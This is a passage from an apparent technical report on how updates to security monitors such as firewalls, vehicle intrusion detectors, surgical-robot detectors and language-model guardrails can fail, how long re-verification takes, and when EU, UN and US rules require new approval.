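Cloudflare's tests sent a large collection of requests through the firewall to check that it blocked attacks and let harmless traffic through. The new rule passed, but the tests did not measure processor use. A few weeks earlier, engineers trying to reduce the firewall's processor use had also mistakenly removed a safeguard against rules that consumed too much processor time.

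Cloudflare released new software over hours or days, first to employees, then to some non-paying customers and then to wider groups. Firewall rules skipped these stages by design so that the company could respond quickly to attacks. It promised to release rules in stages from then on, except in emergencies. But it left other kinds of update on the same fast distribution system, and the two failures in 2025 spread through it, one starting with a data file and the other with an off switch.

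### How urgent were these updates?

None of the four changes that caused the damage was an emergency defence. CrowdStrike's July rules were a routine release to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Cloudflare's November file was one of its regular five-minute refreshes. The December outage came from using the off switch, which was not urgent. The urgent change that month, the larger memory allowance, went out gradually and did not cause the outage. Among the causes of the 2019 outage, Graham-Cumming lists a procedure that allowed a non-emergency rule to go everywhere at once.

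In the model from the first section, another hour of checking adds *a*, the expected harm from one more hour of the attack. For a rule that isn't a response to a known attack, *a* is close to zero, so even a small chance of preventing a crash justifies the hour. The chance that any one update causes a crash may be very small. Cloudflare had handled 476 requests to change firewall rules in the 60 days before its 2019 outage, about 2,900 a year at that rate, and had not had a global outage for six years. But a single faulty update can stop millions of machines, so *H* is large enough for the expected harm from a crash to matter.

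These accounts cover only failures, not the attacks that fast updates stopped. Graham-Cumming gives one example from May 2019, when Cloudflare quickly released a rule against a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint and soon saw a surge of attempts to exploit it. Delaying every update would have left customers exposed during that surge. After the 2025 outages, Cloudflare said that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". That seems right on this evidence, and it suggests that vendors should reserve the fast route for updates that respond to an attack already under way.

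### The kinds of harm

The harm from a faulty update takes four main forms.

| Harm | How an update causes it | Recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The monitor's program fails on a new file or setting, and the controlled system stops with it | CrowdStrike, 2024; Cloudflare's new software, November 2025, and its old software, December 2025 |
| Lost time or memory | The monitor uses so much of the machine that other work slows down or stops | Cloudflare, 2019 |
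| Wrongly blocked actions | The monitor keeps running but rejects harmless activity | Cloudflare's old software, November 2025 |
| Wrong automatic response | The monitor reacts to a false alarm with an action of its own, such as isolating a healthy unit | None in the two companies' reports |

A monitor that only observes can still crash or slow down the system it watches. CrowdStrike's rules were for gathering data, and Cloudflare's 2019 rule could not block anything. Restricting a monitor to observing limits the harm a wrong verdict can do, but it does not prevent crashes or slowdowns when the monitor shares a processor or an operating system with the system it watches, or when requests have to pass through it.

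The four forms also need different tests. Engineers can find wrongly blocked actions by sending the monitor requests it should allow, as Cloudflare's tests did in 2019. To find a crash, they have to load the exact file into the program that will use it. To find lost time, they have to measure processor use under realistic and worst-case inputs. For a wrong automatic response, they have to follow what happens after the alarm, since isolating a unit may affect parts of the system the monitor does not check.

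A monitor's response to an update it cannot read determines how far the harm spreads. Cloudflare concluded that in November the software should have continued with sensible default values or let traffic through without a bot score. It now prefers to keep using the last file that worked, an approach it calls failing stale. If no such file is available, it chooses for each product whether to fail open or closed. The bot detector fails open, because websites would rather admit some bots than turn everyone away. A gateway that approves an agent's payments might reasonably fail closed. Keeping the last working file suits both, since it loses only the protection the new file would have added.

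A failed monitor can slow its own repair. In all three of Cloudflare's outages, the company's own security controls kept engineers from tools they needed, partly because those tools ran behind the services that had failed. CrowdStrike could not easily send a correction to a computer that would not start.

### Vehicles, plants and AI services

CrowdStrike's failure affected hospitals and airlines, among others, but the reports concern their Windows computers and do not establish that any medical device or aircraft control failed. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare reports also do not discuss intrusion detectors in cars, monitors in industrial plants or guardrails on language models, so they give no figure for how often updates to those monitors go wrong and no reason to think such failures are rare.

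An outage like Cloudflare's in November could happen at a provider of AI agents. A guardrail that classifies every tool call may also load new data automatically, and a malformed file could stop it or make it reject everything. The agents would then be unable to act until the provider restored an older file. The provider controls the servers, so nobody would have to repair customers' machines, but the service could still be down for hours. In November, Cloudflare's engineers took a little over two hours to become confident that the file was the cause, and almost another hour to replace it everywhere.

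In a car, a CAN detector on its own control unit would normally fail open if an update crashed it. But if the detector shares a unit with driving functions and nothing isolates it, as in AUTOSAR's standard design, a rule as slow as Cloudflare's could delay those functions. Recovery would probably take longer than it did at Cloudflare. A manufacturer can stop sending a bad file within minutes, but it may be unable to reach a car that has already loaded the file. If the affected unit crashes whenever it starts, someone may have to repair the car in person.

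## What has to be re-verified after an update, and how long does it take?

A manufacturer has good reason to check an update before releasing it, because a bad one may mean repairing cars by hand. How much it must check depends more on what the changed program shares with the rest of the car than on the size of the change.

Suppose an engineer writes a new detector for the flooding attack from the first section. A rule that destroys every all-zero message would also destroy harmless messages at a red light, so the detector uses timing as well. Every CAN message carries an identifier, a number that marks what kind of message it is. The detector destroys an all-zero message only if it arrives much too soon after the last message with the same identifier. The change is a code patch, because remembering when each identifier last appeared takes about ten new lines of code and a table of arrival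 times. The detector runs on the same control unit as part of the braking software.

### From impact analysis to assessment

Re-verification starts with change impact analysis, in which the team works out what the patch can affect and therefore what to check again. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, requires the analysis to identify the affected software modules and the earlier safety activities that the team must repeat. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) studied a maker of industrial control systems whose developers answer twelve written questions before they commit a change. The questions include which product versions have the problem, which documents need to change and which tests to run again. For the detector, the answers should mention the braking software,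 which shares its memory and processor. If the analysis misses a dependency like this, nobody may think to test it later. Borg and colleagues note that inadequate impact analysis has contributed to accidents.

Another engineer then reviews the code, and a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, checks for common mistakes. The standard CAN identifier has 11 bits, which allows 2,048 values, so the table has 2,048 entries. But CAN also has a 29-bit identifier. If a message with this longer identifier arrives, the detector could write the arrival time far past the end of the table, into memory that belongs to the braking software. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed because it read past the end of a list. Writing past the end can be worse, because it may silently change another program's data.

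Regression tests repeat old tests to check whether the change has broken anything that used to work. Suppose the table starts full of zeros, so the detector behaves as if it had last seen every identifier at time zero. The first wheel-speed message arrives within milliseconds of startup and contains only zeros because the car is standing still, so the detector destroys it. Any old test that starts the car and checks the wheel speeds would reveal this.

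*Integrating System and Process Characteristics into Regression Test Optimization* (Elsner, 2023) reports that running every test after each change can take hours or even days, so teams often select the tests that seem relevant. Many selection methods look only at changes to source code. Elsner warns that changes to configuration and data files can also alter a program's behaviour, and about a third of commits in open-source projects include such files. A tool that checks only source code might select no tests for a new file of detection rules.

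Timing analysis estimates each task's worst-case execution time and checks that every task still meets its deadline. Suppose the new lines take 5 microseconds per message, the detector can interrupt the braking software, and the braking software must finish a cycle every 10 milliseconds. A flood might deliver 40 messages in one cycle, which would add 0.2 milliseconds. If the braking software had only 0.1 milliseconds to spare, it would miss its deadline, but only during the attack that the patch should stop, so tests on ordinary traffic would not reveal the problem.

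Simulations leave things out, so the team also tests the patch on real control units and in vehicles. For example, the unit's clock might restart when the car wakes from sleep while the table keeps its old times, and the detector would then calculate nonsensical gaps. A simulator that always starts with an empty table would miss this. Tests on real hardware are slow. *Severity-Aware Prioritization of System-Level Regression Tests in Automotive Software* (Würsching, Elsner and colleagues, 2023) reports that people at the truck maker MAN commonly test the whole system by hand and judge it only by its outward behaviour.

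Next, the team revises the safety case, which may state that the detector never uses more than 3% of the processor. At 4,000 messages a second, the patch adds 2 percentage points, so the actual maximum is now 5%. Even if every test passed, somebody still has to show that the safety argument holds at 5%.

An independent assessor then examines the argument and its evidence. The assessor is unlikely to find a coding mistake that the tests missed, but may notice that the hardware tests used an earlier build, or that developers and testers relied on the same wrong assumption. CrowdStrike's validator had the second problem, since it checked new rules against an incorrect definition.

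In the update cycle that Mugarza and colleagues describe, engineers confirm that the update is compatible with the particular device before authorising its installation, and they verify the result afterwards.

### Why ten lines can reopen so much

In the example, the overwritten memory and the missed deadline both harm the braking software, which nobody changed, so testing the detector alone would find neither fault. Mugarza Inchausti (2019), in *Quarantine-mode based Live Patching for Zero Downtime Safety-critical Systems*, applies the same reasoning to parts with no safety role, such as data loggers and graphical interfaces. Before engineers update one, they have to ensure the new version will not harm the system's safety or timing.

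A small edit to source code can change much of the program that the compiler produces when it translates that code into machine instructions. Adding ten lines moves the code after them to new addresses, and instructions that refer to those addresses change too. *Minimal Binary Patching for Safety-Critical Systems* (Awadhutkar, Tamrawi and Sauceda, 2026) reports a single source change that altered thousands of bytes after recompiling. Most such differences are probably harmless, but the old tests were run on the earlier compiled version, and comparing the two files will not easily reveal which differences matter. If the team also changes its compiler, it may have to qualify the new one, which means showing that it can be trusted for safety work. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists compiler qualification among the tasks that recur as manufacturers update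 automated vehicles.

How much evidence a car maker needs depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines four levels, from A to D. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm. The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* assigns D to braking and steering, B to perception and QM to entertainment, and notes that automated vehicles run all of these functions on shared hardware.

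ASIL D affects even how programmers write code. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotpatching system for car control units designed around such constraints. The system avoids recursion (functions that call themselves) and never reserves new memory while the program is running. It also works on source code because engineers must be able to trace each part of the source to the machine code and back, and the team would have to re-establish that traceability for a rebuilt program. According to the paper, certification at this level covers the whole system, including sensors, actuators and mechanical linkages.

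A detector with its own control unit might need only a QM rating. If it shares a unit with the brakes, ISO 26262 requires the team either to show that the detector cannot interfere with the braking software or to develop the detector to ASIL D as well.

Other industries grade safety in similar ways. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest. Safety engineers avoid unnecessary changes. Mugarza and colleagues list two necessary ones: correcting faults that led to incidents and adapting to new safety legislation. Their list does not include security patches for flaws that nobody has yet exploited.

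DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, grades programs by how serious their failure would be. Higher levels require more evidence that the tests have exercised all of the code. The standard also allows evidence to be reused. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) draws on interviews with 18 experts in DO-178C and the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The experts reported reusing as much evidence as possible for minor changes, and assessors do not re-evaluate unchanged parts. Vendors and assessors negotiate how much of the old evidence still counts.

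An update does not always require re-verifying the whole system, but it is hard to show that the rest is unaffected. *Secure Software Development in the Era of Fluid Multi-party Open Software* (2021) calls full recertification after a change to certified code wasteful, but adds that automating a narrower evaluation would require reliable techniques for identifying which security properties the change affects. The engineers in the study by Borg and colleagues seldom struggled to find the affected code, but had more trouble finding the affected requirements, documents and tests, especially tests affected only indirectly. One engineer admitted that he had no way of knowing whether his answers were true.

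### How many hours the work takes

The most detailed estimates also come from Borg and colleagues, who interviewed 14 people at the control-system maker, in Sweden and India. Its product has more than a million lines of code and needs certification to SIL 2. Twelve of the interviewees estimated the average time for one impact analysis:

| Average time for one impact analysis | Interviewees |
|---|---|
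| Less than an hour | 2 |
| 1–2 hours | 3 |
| 4–6 hours | 4 |
| 1–2 days | 3 |

These are estimates from memory at one company. They vary partly because some parts of the system are more complex than others, and partly because it is hard to separate the time spent on the analysis from the time spent understanding the problem. Experienced developers were also faster. The shortest times may come from developers who fixed the same fault in several product versions and copied parts of an earlier analysis. Two senior developers said that even a quick analysis takes an hour or two if you answer the questions honestly.

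One senior engineer's rule of thumb was that a normal issue takes about one person-week to resolve, including a tenth of that for the impact analysis. A patch like the detector's might therefore need half a day for the analysis and the rest of the week for the repair and its immediate tests. The estimate probably excludes the final assessment, because the company presents its safety case to an external assessor only after development ends.

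For cars, Liu and colleagues write that revalidation after an update often takes months, and they cite two sources. One is a blog post from TestGrid, a company that sells testing software. It explains why testing matters and gives no duration. The other is the MAN study by Würsching and colleagues, which is about the best order in which to run tests. Its abstract describes testing as costly and feedback as slow, but does not put a figure on revalidation. (The study found that simple rules based on past results and test costs achieved 85–90% of the possible reduction in feedback time. Developers learn of failures sooner that way, but a release that needs every test still has to wait for the last one.)

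The claim may still be right, because two of the four *Patchlings* researchers work for Bosch, a large supplier of vehicle electronics, and may know from experience how long revalidation takes. But "months" would then be an informed opinion, and it doesn't show how the time differs between small and large patches.

The best-known figures for aviation are just as poorly supported. Aviation Today (2017) reported a talk in which a US Homeland Security official named Hickey said that changing one line of avionics code costs $1 million and takes a year. He was arguing that airlines cannot afford to patch every aircraft whenever somebody finds a flaw, and he gave no breakdown of either figure. The year is the time to "implement" the change, which may include installing it across a fleet. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), on the cybersecurity standard for vehicles, mentions in passing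 that a one-line avionics change can cost millions of dollars. The two cost figures may have a common origin, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* reports, based on interviews, that evaluating a whole security product under the Common Criteria takes about a year on average. A small change takes less time. One interviewee said that a vendor can maintain a certified product for two years before it needs re-evaluation. The researchers also found guidance that a certified product does not need recertification even if it contains a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a publicly known vulnerability. They call this alarming.

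No comparable public measurements appear to exist for rail or medical devices. For rail, there is only an argument between engineers on a safety mailing list. Barnes (2016), who works for Rolls-Royce, wrote in *Partly Off Topic* that changing the software changes the system, so recertification is necessary. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, replied with a hypothetical service that distributes encryption keys for train control and may have a serious flaw. Finding out whether it does would take a day or so, by which time an attacker might already be in, and the alternative would be to stop every long-distance train in the country. Ladkin said he would be tempted to patch without checking. Barnes answered that a system whose security depends on a single piece of unassured software is badly designed. That is true, but it does not help an operator who already has such a system.

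### Working time and waiting time

A junior developer in the study by Borg and colleagues said that the longest impact analysis had taken several months of calendar time. An analysis has only twelve questions, so most of that time was presumably spent waiting. Developers also had to return to analyses up to six months old and work out what they had meant.

Waiting for equipment can delay testing. Launchable, which sells test-selection software, describes long queues at BMW to run tests on one type of head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. Where people run the tests by hand, as at MAN, a shortage of testers presumably causes delays too. Car makers also leave a growing share of testing to suppliers, which *Test Case Specification Techniques and System Testing Tools in the Automotive Industry* (2025) says complicates the process. Each handover can add a further delay.

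An update may also have to wait for an assessor. According to one interviewee in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, assessors visit an aviation project about three times a year on average during development. At that rate, a patch that needed a visit and had just missed one could wait four months for perhaps a few days of work. Installing a finished update may take longer still. Mugarza Inchausti points out that most updates require a shutdown and restart, which operators of some safety-critical systems cannot accept, so those systems stay vulnerable.

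In the model from the first section, a day of testing adds *a*, the expected harm from the attack, but reduces *p*(*T*), the chance that a fault remains. A day in a queue adds *a* without reducing *p*(*T*). Shortening the queue is therefore the safest way to reduce the exposure window, because it removes no check. More test hardware or an assessor on call may help more than faster tests.

Manufacturers also have a financial reason to delay updates. Rebuilding the program, repeating the full tests and presenting the safety case cost nearly as much for ten changed lines as for a thousand, so it is cheaper to collect changes into one release. An urgent detector patch may then have to wait for unrelated work on the brakes.

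### Learned monitors

If engineers retrain a detector by replacing only the model's learned numbers and keeping its structure, the program code stays the same and the model needs the same amount of memory. Its worst-case execution time should hardly change either, because a neural network of fixed size usually performs the same number of calculations whatever those numbers are. Retraining therefore mostly avoids the effects that spread from the ten-line patch to the braking software, but it may change the detector's decisions on any message.

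The usual verification steps are poorly suited to a retrained model. Impact analysis can trace ten changed lines of code to particular functions, but it cannot narrow down the effects of retraining. A reviewer can read the code that runs the model but learns almost nothing from thousands of changed weights. Tests that exercise every line of code also prove little, because a neural network runs the same lines for harmless and malicious messages.

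A learned detector also has no complete specification to test against. The ten-line patch has a clear requirement, to destroy an all-zero message that arrives too soon. The detector must recognise attacks, including some that nobody has seen, and its training examples cover only some of them. Engineers can state some limits on its behaviour, for instance that it must never block a valid braking message, but they cannot list every such message in advance.

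They can at least compare the old and new versions on recorded traffic and examine every message on which the two disagree. A computer finds the disagreements quickly, but deciding which version was right could take a person far longer than reviewing ten lines.

Engineers can also verify a detector statistically. If it flags none of *n* independent harmless messages, they can say with about 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a billion, they need about three billion messages without an error. At Kidmose and Meng's rate of a million messages every five to ten minutes, that takes 250 to 500 hours of driving. The test would have to run longer in practice because messages in real traffic are not independent. A car at a red light, for example, sends nearly the same ones repeatedly. Even at one false positive in a billion, a detector would wrongly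 destroy a message every 80 to 170 hours of driving, or hundreds of times a day across 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day.

Engineers don't have to repeat the driving for each new version, because they can replay the recordings faster than real time. That makes frequent retraining possible, but they still need fresh traffic from time to time. If a version fails and they adjust it until it passes, they have partly fitted it to those recordings, and the 3/*n* rule no longer holds. Replays also don't show how a car responds to the detector. When a detector destroys a message in a real car, the sender transmits it again and other units may respond to its absence. A retrained detector that can block messages therefore has to be tested again on real hardware, even if its code has not changed.

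## When does the law require new approval for a security update?

After engineers retest an updated detector, they may still need permission to release it. In Europe, a government authority must approve a car model before anyone may sell it, a process called type approval. In the United States, a medical device generally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. In the EU, many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an assessor designated by a government. Providers of hosted language models usually need no such permission. Where approval is required, it covers the product as it stood on a certain date, so the law must also specify which later changes require new approval.

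### Vehicles

Two regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) govern cybersecurity and software updates in vehicles. According to the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the EU has applied the cybersecurity regulation to new models since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024. (The United States has no equivalent, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.)

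UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) more or less requires car makers to fit an intrusion detector, since every vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent attacks. Its list of threats includes flooding a CAN bus, the attack from the first section. Manufacturers must keep monitoring cars on the road and report to the authority at least once a year. They must also deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which could mean days or months.

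The authority first audits the manufacturer's procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then approves each vehicle type. Under paragraph 8.1, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects the type's cybersecurity performance or the documents on which its approval is based.

Security updates are not exempt. If anything, the wording applies to them more directly than to other updates, because engineers write new detection rules to change cybersecurity performance. A manufacturer could argue that the authority approved both the detector and a process for updating it, so a routine new rule does not change the approved performance. That reading is more workable for frequent detection updates, but it is harder to defend for a code patch like the ten-line one in the last section, which gave the detector a new ability.

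Once notified, the authority may either decide, without a new assessment, that the vehicle still complies, or assess the change and ask for another test report. The authority has no deadline for this decision, and paragraph 8 contains no rule on whether the manufacturer may release the update in the meantime. In Italy, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) allows about a month for a reply, but only for changes to the manufacturer's management system.

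The companion regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), covers how vehicle manufacturers prepare and install updates. For every update, they must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those are type-approved, and whether they sought approval. They must also confirm that the update passed verification. The definitions (in full in Glama's online copy, *UN Regulation No. 156*) count a change of configuration parameters as a software update and treat data as part of software. These requirements therefore also apply to new rules, thresholds and model weights.

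The manufacturer has to judge whether the old test results still apply to the updated vehicle. Brakes have separate type approvals, so this judgement depends on what the detector shares with them. If the ten-line patch runs on the braking unit and might delay the braking software, the manufacturer may need to extend the approval of the brakes. A written record is probably enough if the patch runs on a separate unit and can only raise alarms.

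Regulation 156 also requires that a car can return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. This protects the car during installation, but it would not help with a rule that installs correctly and then destroys the wrong messages.

Type approval was designed for new cars and fits cars already on the road less well. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) summarises amendments to thirteen regulations that a UNECE working group discussed in September 2026. The amendments would let manufacturers get approvals that distinguish the software in cars already registered from the software in new ones. Manufacturers could also keep an approval open after production ends by obtaining extensions for updates. The amendments, which are still pending, would make it easier to get approval for an update to an old car, but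 manufacturers would still need that approval.

### Medical devices in the United States

Many moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any later change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", as quoted by the consultancy Innolitics.

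FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) has a flowchart for applying this test. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory (2016) quotes the draft version of the flowchart's security question, which is whether the change is "solely to strengthen cybersecurity" and has no other impact on the software or the device. If so, the manufacturer documents its reasons and releases the update without a new 510(k), as National Law Review explains. Otherwise, the manufacturer moves on to other questions, including whether the change introduces a new risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already mitigate.

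The flowchart is FDA guidance, which creates no enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes about another FDA document. The manufacturer decides whether an update needs new approval and bears the risk that FDA later disagrees.

In December 2022, Congress added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. Their makers must provide patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and for critical ones as soon as possible outside that cycle. The section sets no number of days, but FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use gives makers an incentive to act within set periods. A maker can avoid filing a formal report if it warns customers of a serious vulnerability within 30 days, distributes a validated fix within 60, and belongs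 to an information-sharing group, provided nobody has come to serious harm. CISA's strictest limit, by comparison, is three days.

The law requires device makers to patch quickly but does not make approval easier. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, reads section 524B as leaving the threshold for a new 510(k) unchanged. This seems right, because the section mostly concerns what a maker must show when applying. The threshold also stayed the same in February 2026, when FDA reissued its main cybersecurity guidance. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the new version replaces references to FDA's old quality-system rules.

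A manufacturer of an AI medical device can get approval for changes before an attack happens by including a predetermined change control plan in its application. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described there without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the final guidance, which also covers when a change still needs a new application. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan has to describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them, and what effects they could have.

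The maker still runs every test in the plan, so the chance of an undetected fault should be no higher. FDA's review no longer adds to the exposure window because it took place before the attack. However, the plan has to describe the update before anyone knows what the update will be for.

### The European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. It leaves out medical devices and cars, which have their own rules. It covers many industrial machines and intrusion detectors sold as separate products. Those detectors need an outside assessment before sale.

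Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and, where technically feasible, deliver security updates separately from new features. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. (The 24 hours apply to the warning, not the fix.)

Separating updates should help with a delay described in the last section, where unrelated work on the brakes held up an urgent detector patch. A new detection rule is fairly easy to separate, but a retrained model is harder because retraining can change any of its decisions.

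The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change after sale that affects compliance with the Act's essential security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Recital 39, in the Act's introductory text, excludes from this definition security updates that reduce cybersecurity risk and do not change the product's intended purpose. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but are not legally binding.

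The exclusion covers most detection updates, but it may not cover all. The essential requirements include minimising harm to the availability of other devices and networks. An update with a new detection rule that makes a plant's detector more likely to cut off a healthy controller might reduce the risk of attack and still put the product in breach of that requirement. An assessor could reasonably call the update a substantial modification.

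The EU's AI Act defines the same term differently. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The Act has no exemption for security updates, but a provider can plan retraining in advance, much as a device maker can in the United States. Under Article 43(4), planned changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications.

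These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cars are largely outside the Act's high-risk rules. Both Acts require the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines matter for monitors because neither Act's definition of the term mentions monitors.

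Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, if a notified body has approved the design of an individual device, as it does for the riskiest classes, any change that could affect safety and performance also needs the body's approval.

| Rules | What triggers a new decision | Exemption for security updates | Time limit for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | A modification that affects cybersecurity performance or the approval documents; the authority decides whether to reassess | None | "Reasonable timeframe" |
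| UN Regulation 156 | A modification that affects the vehicle type's technical performance or the required documents | None | None |
| FDA's 510(k) rules and section 524B | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, if it only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other impact | Regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical flaws |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, riskiest classes | A change that could affect safety and performance | None in the approval rule | None in the approval rule |
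| Cyber Resilience Act | A substantial modification | Yes, in a recital, if it reduces cybersecurity risk and leaves the purpose alone | "Without delay" |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | None, but changes planned in the first assessment don't count | None |

In terms of the first section's model, most of these triggers depend on *H*, the harm a faulty update could do, and none depends directly on *a*, the daily harm from the attack. So an update that could affect safety needs the same approval whether or not attackers are already using the flaw.

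### A retrained detector in a surgical robot

Suppose a surgeon operates a robot from a console, and a machine-learning detector checks the commands between the console and the robot for signs of forgery. When a new attack appears, the manufacturer retrains the detector on recordings of it without changing the program code.

If the detector can only alert the surgical team, the US rules are fairly easy to satisfy. The update serves only cybersecurity, and a false alarm would distract the team but not move or stop the robot. The manufacturer would probably record its reasoning and release the update.

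A detector that can also freeze the robot's arm still has a security purpose, so the answer to the first part of FDA's question stays the same. The answer to the second part changes because a retrained model may freeze the arm during a normal operation, perhaps with an instrument inside the patient. The manufacturer can claim that the update has no other impact only if it has evidence that false stops have not become more common or more dangerous.

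Without that evidence, the exemption does not apply, but the robot might still not need a new 510(k). FDA may have cleared it with the freezing function, and the surgeon may be able to release the arm at once. In that case, a false stop is a known risk that the design already mitigates. But that mitigation might have been adequate for one false stop in 10,000 operations and not for one in 100. RAPS, a society for regulatory staff, reported that under the 2016 draft a change would probably need a 510(k) if it could "cause or modify" a hazardous situation. A hundredfold increase in false stops would very likely meet that description.

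FDA's published examples fit security monitors badly. When a change needs a new application, FDA distinguishes changes that may affect cybersecurity from those unlikely to. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes an example of the second kind, a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. A retrained intrusion detector matches that description, even though it is retrained specifically to change the robot's cybersecurity. A reviewer would presumably notice this, because FDA says it will also consider known security concerns, not only the type of change.

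A change control plan would have avoided much of this uncertainty. The manufacturer could have proposed to retrain the same model on new attack recordings, leaving its inputs, its size and its ability to freeze the arm unchanged. The plan could require each new version to process recordings of 3,000 normal operations without a false stop. That result would support a false-stop rate below one in 1,000 operations, by the 3/*n* rule and under the same conditions as in the last section. A surgical team might want a much lower rate, which would require more recordings. An intrusion detector is an unusual candidate for such a plan because FDA wrote the 2025 guidance for AI that carries out a device's own functions, but the underlying statute does not limit these plans to AI.

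In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act would not apply to the robot, because it is a medical device. It could apply to the detector if another company sold it to the hospital as a separate security product. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer would need a notified body's approval for a retrained detector that could affect safety by freezing the arm, if that body had approved the robot's design. The regulation's approval rule makes no exception for security changes.

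The detector also seems to be a safety component under the AI Act, because the Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health, and the detector can freeze the arm. The manufacturer would have only a weak argument under recital 55, which says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. That recital is about critical infrastructure, such as water and power supplies, and even if it covered medical devices, it would be hard to apply to a detector that can stop an operation. From August 2028, retraining the detector could therefore require a new conformity assessment if it affected, say, compliance with the Act's accuracy or robustness requirements, unless the manufacturer had planned the retraining in the first assessment.

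The exemptions therefore work well for a monitor that only raises alarms, but it is doubtful that they cover one that can also stop the device. That limit is roughly right, given how much harm a false stop could do. It also gives manufacturers a reason to keep the two functions separate, so that they can improve the alarms quickly and change the rule for freezing the arm only after a full review.

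### Hosted language models

No law appears to require a provider to get approval before it changes a guardrail on a hosted language model. The Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers products, and a model that customers use only as an online service generally falls outside it. The medical and vehicle rules apply only when the model is part of a medical device or a vehicle.

A 2024 EU regulation on the security of digital services (Implementing Regulation 2024/2690) comes closest to requiring verification of such updates. It applies to companies including cloud providers, content delivery networks and managed security providers. They must test changes to software and configuration before putting them into operation, as thoroughly as the risk warrants. In an emergency, they may depart from the usual procedure if they record why. They may also decline to install a security patch whose disadvantages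 outweigh its benefits if they justify the decision in writing.

A retrained guardrail is a change to software or configuration, so the duty would cover it if the provider counts as a cloud service. A company that sells access to a language model over the internet plausibly does. But the company would run the tests itself, and no authority would have to approve the results before release.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce any systemic risks. It does not require a new evaluation for each change to a guardrail.

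The high-risk rules could apply to a guardrail indirectly. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on another provider's hosted model. If the provider updates the model's guardrail and the tool starts rejecting harmless applications, the tool may no longer comply with the Act. From December 2027, the company that built the tool would be responsible for any new conformity assessment. It might not know about the update unless its contract required the provider to announce guardrail changes.

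California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but adding a guardrail rule to an unchanged model would rarely require a report. The law does not list tests for guardrail updates, but a developer that promises such tests in its framework is legally required to carry them out.

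## How long should an update be tested before everyone gets it?

A provider that can change a guardrail without anyone's permission still has to decide how long to test the change, as does a device maker whose update qualifies for FDA's security exemption. System administrators have faced the same choice for decades, because a patch that fixes a security flaw in a server may also break the server.

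### Ten days or thirty

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, weighed the risk of installing a faulty patch against the risk of a break-in. While an administrator waits, the first risk falls as other people install the patch and report trouble, and the second rises as attack tools spread. Their rule is to patch on the first day when the expected cost of a faulty patch, including the work of installing it, is no higher than the expected cost of a break-in.

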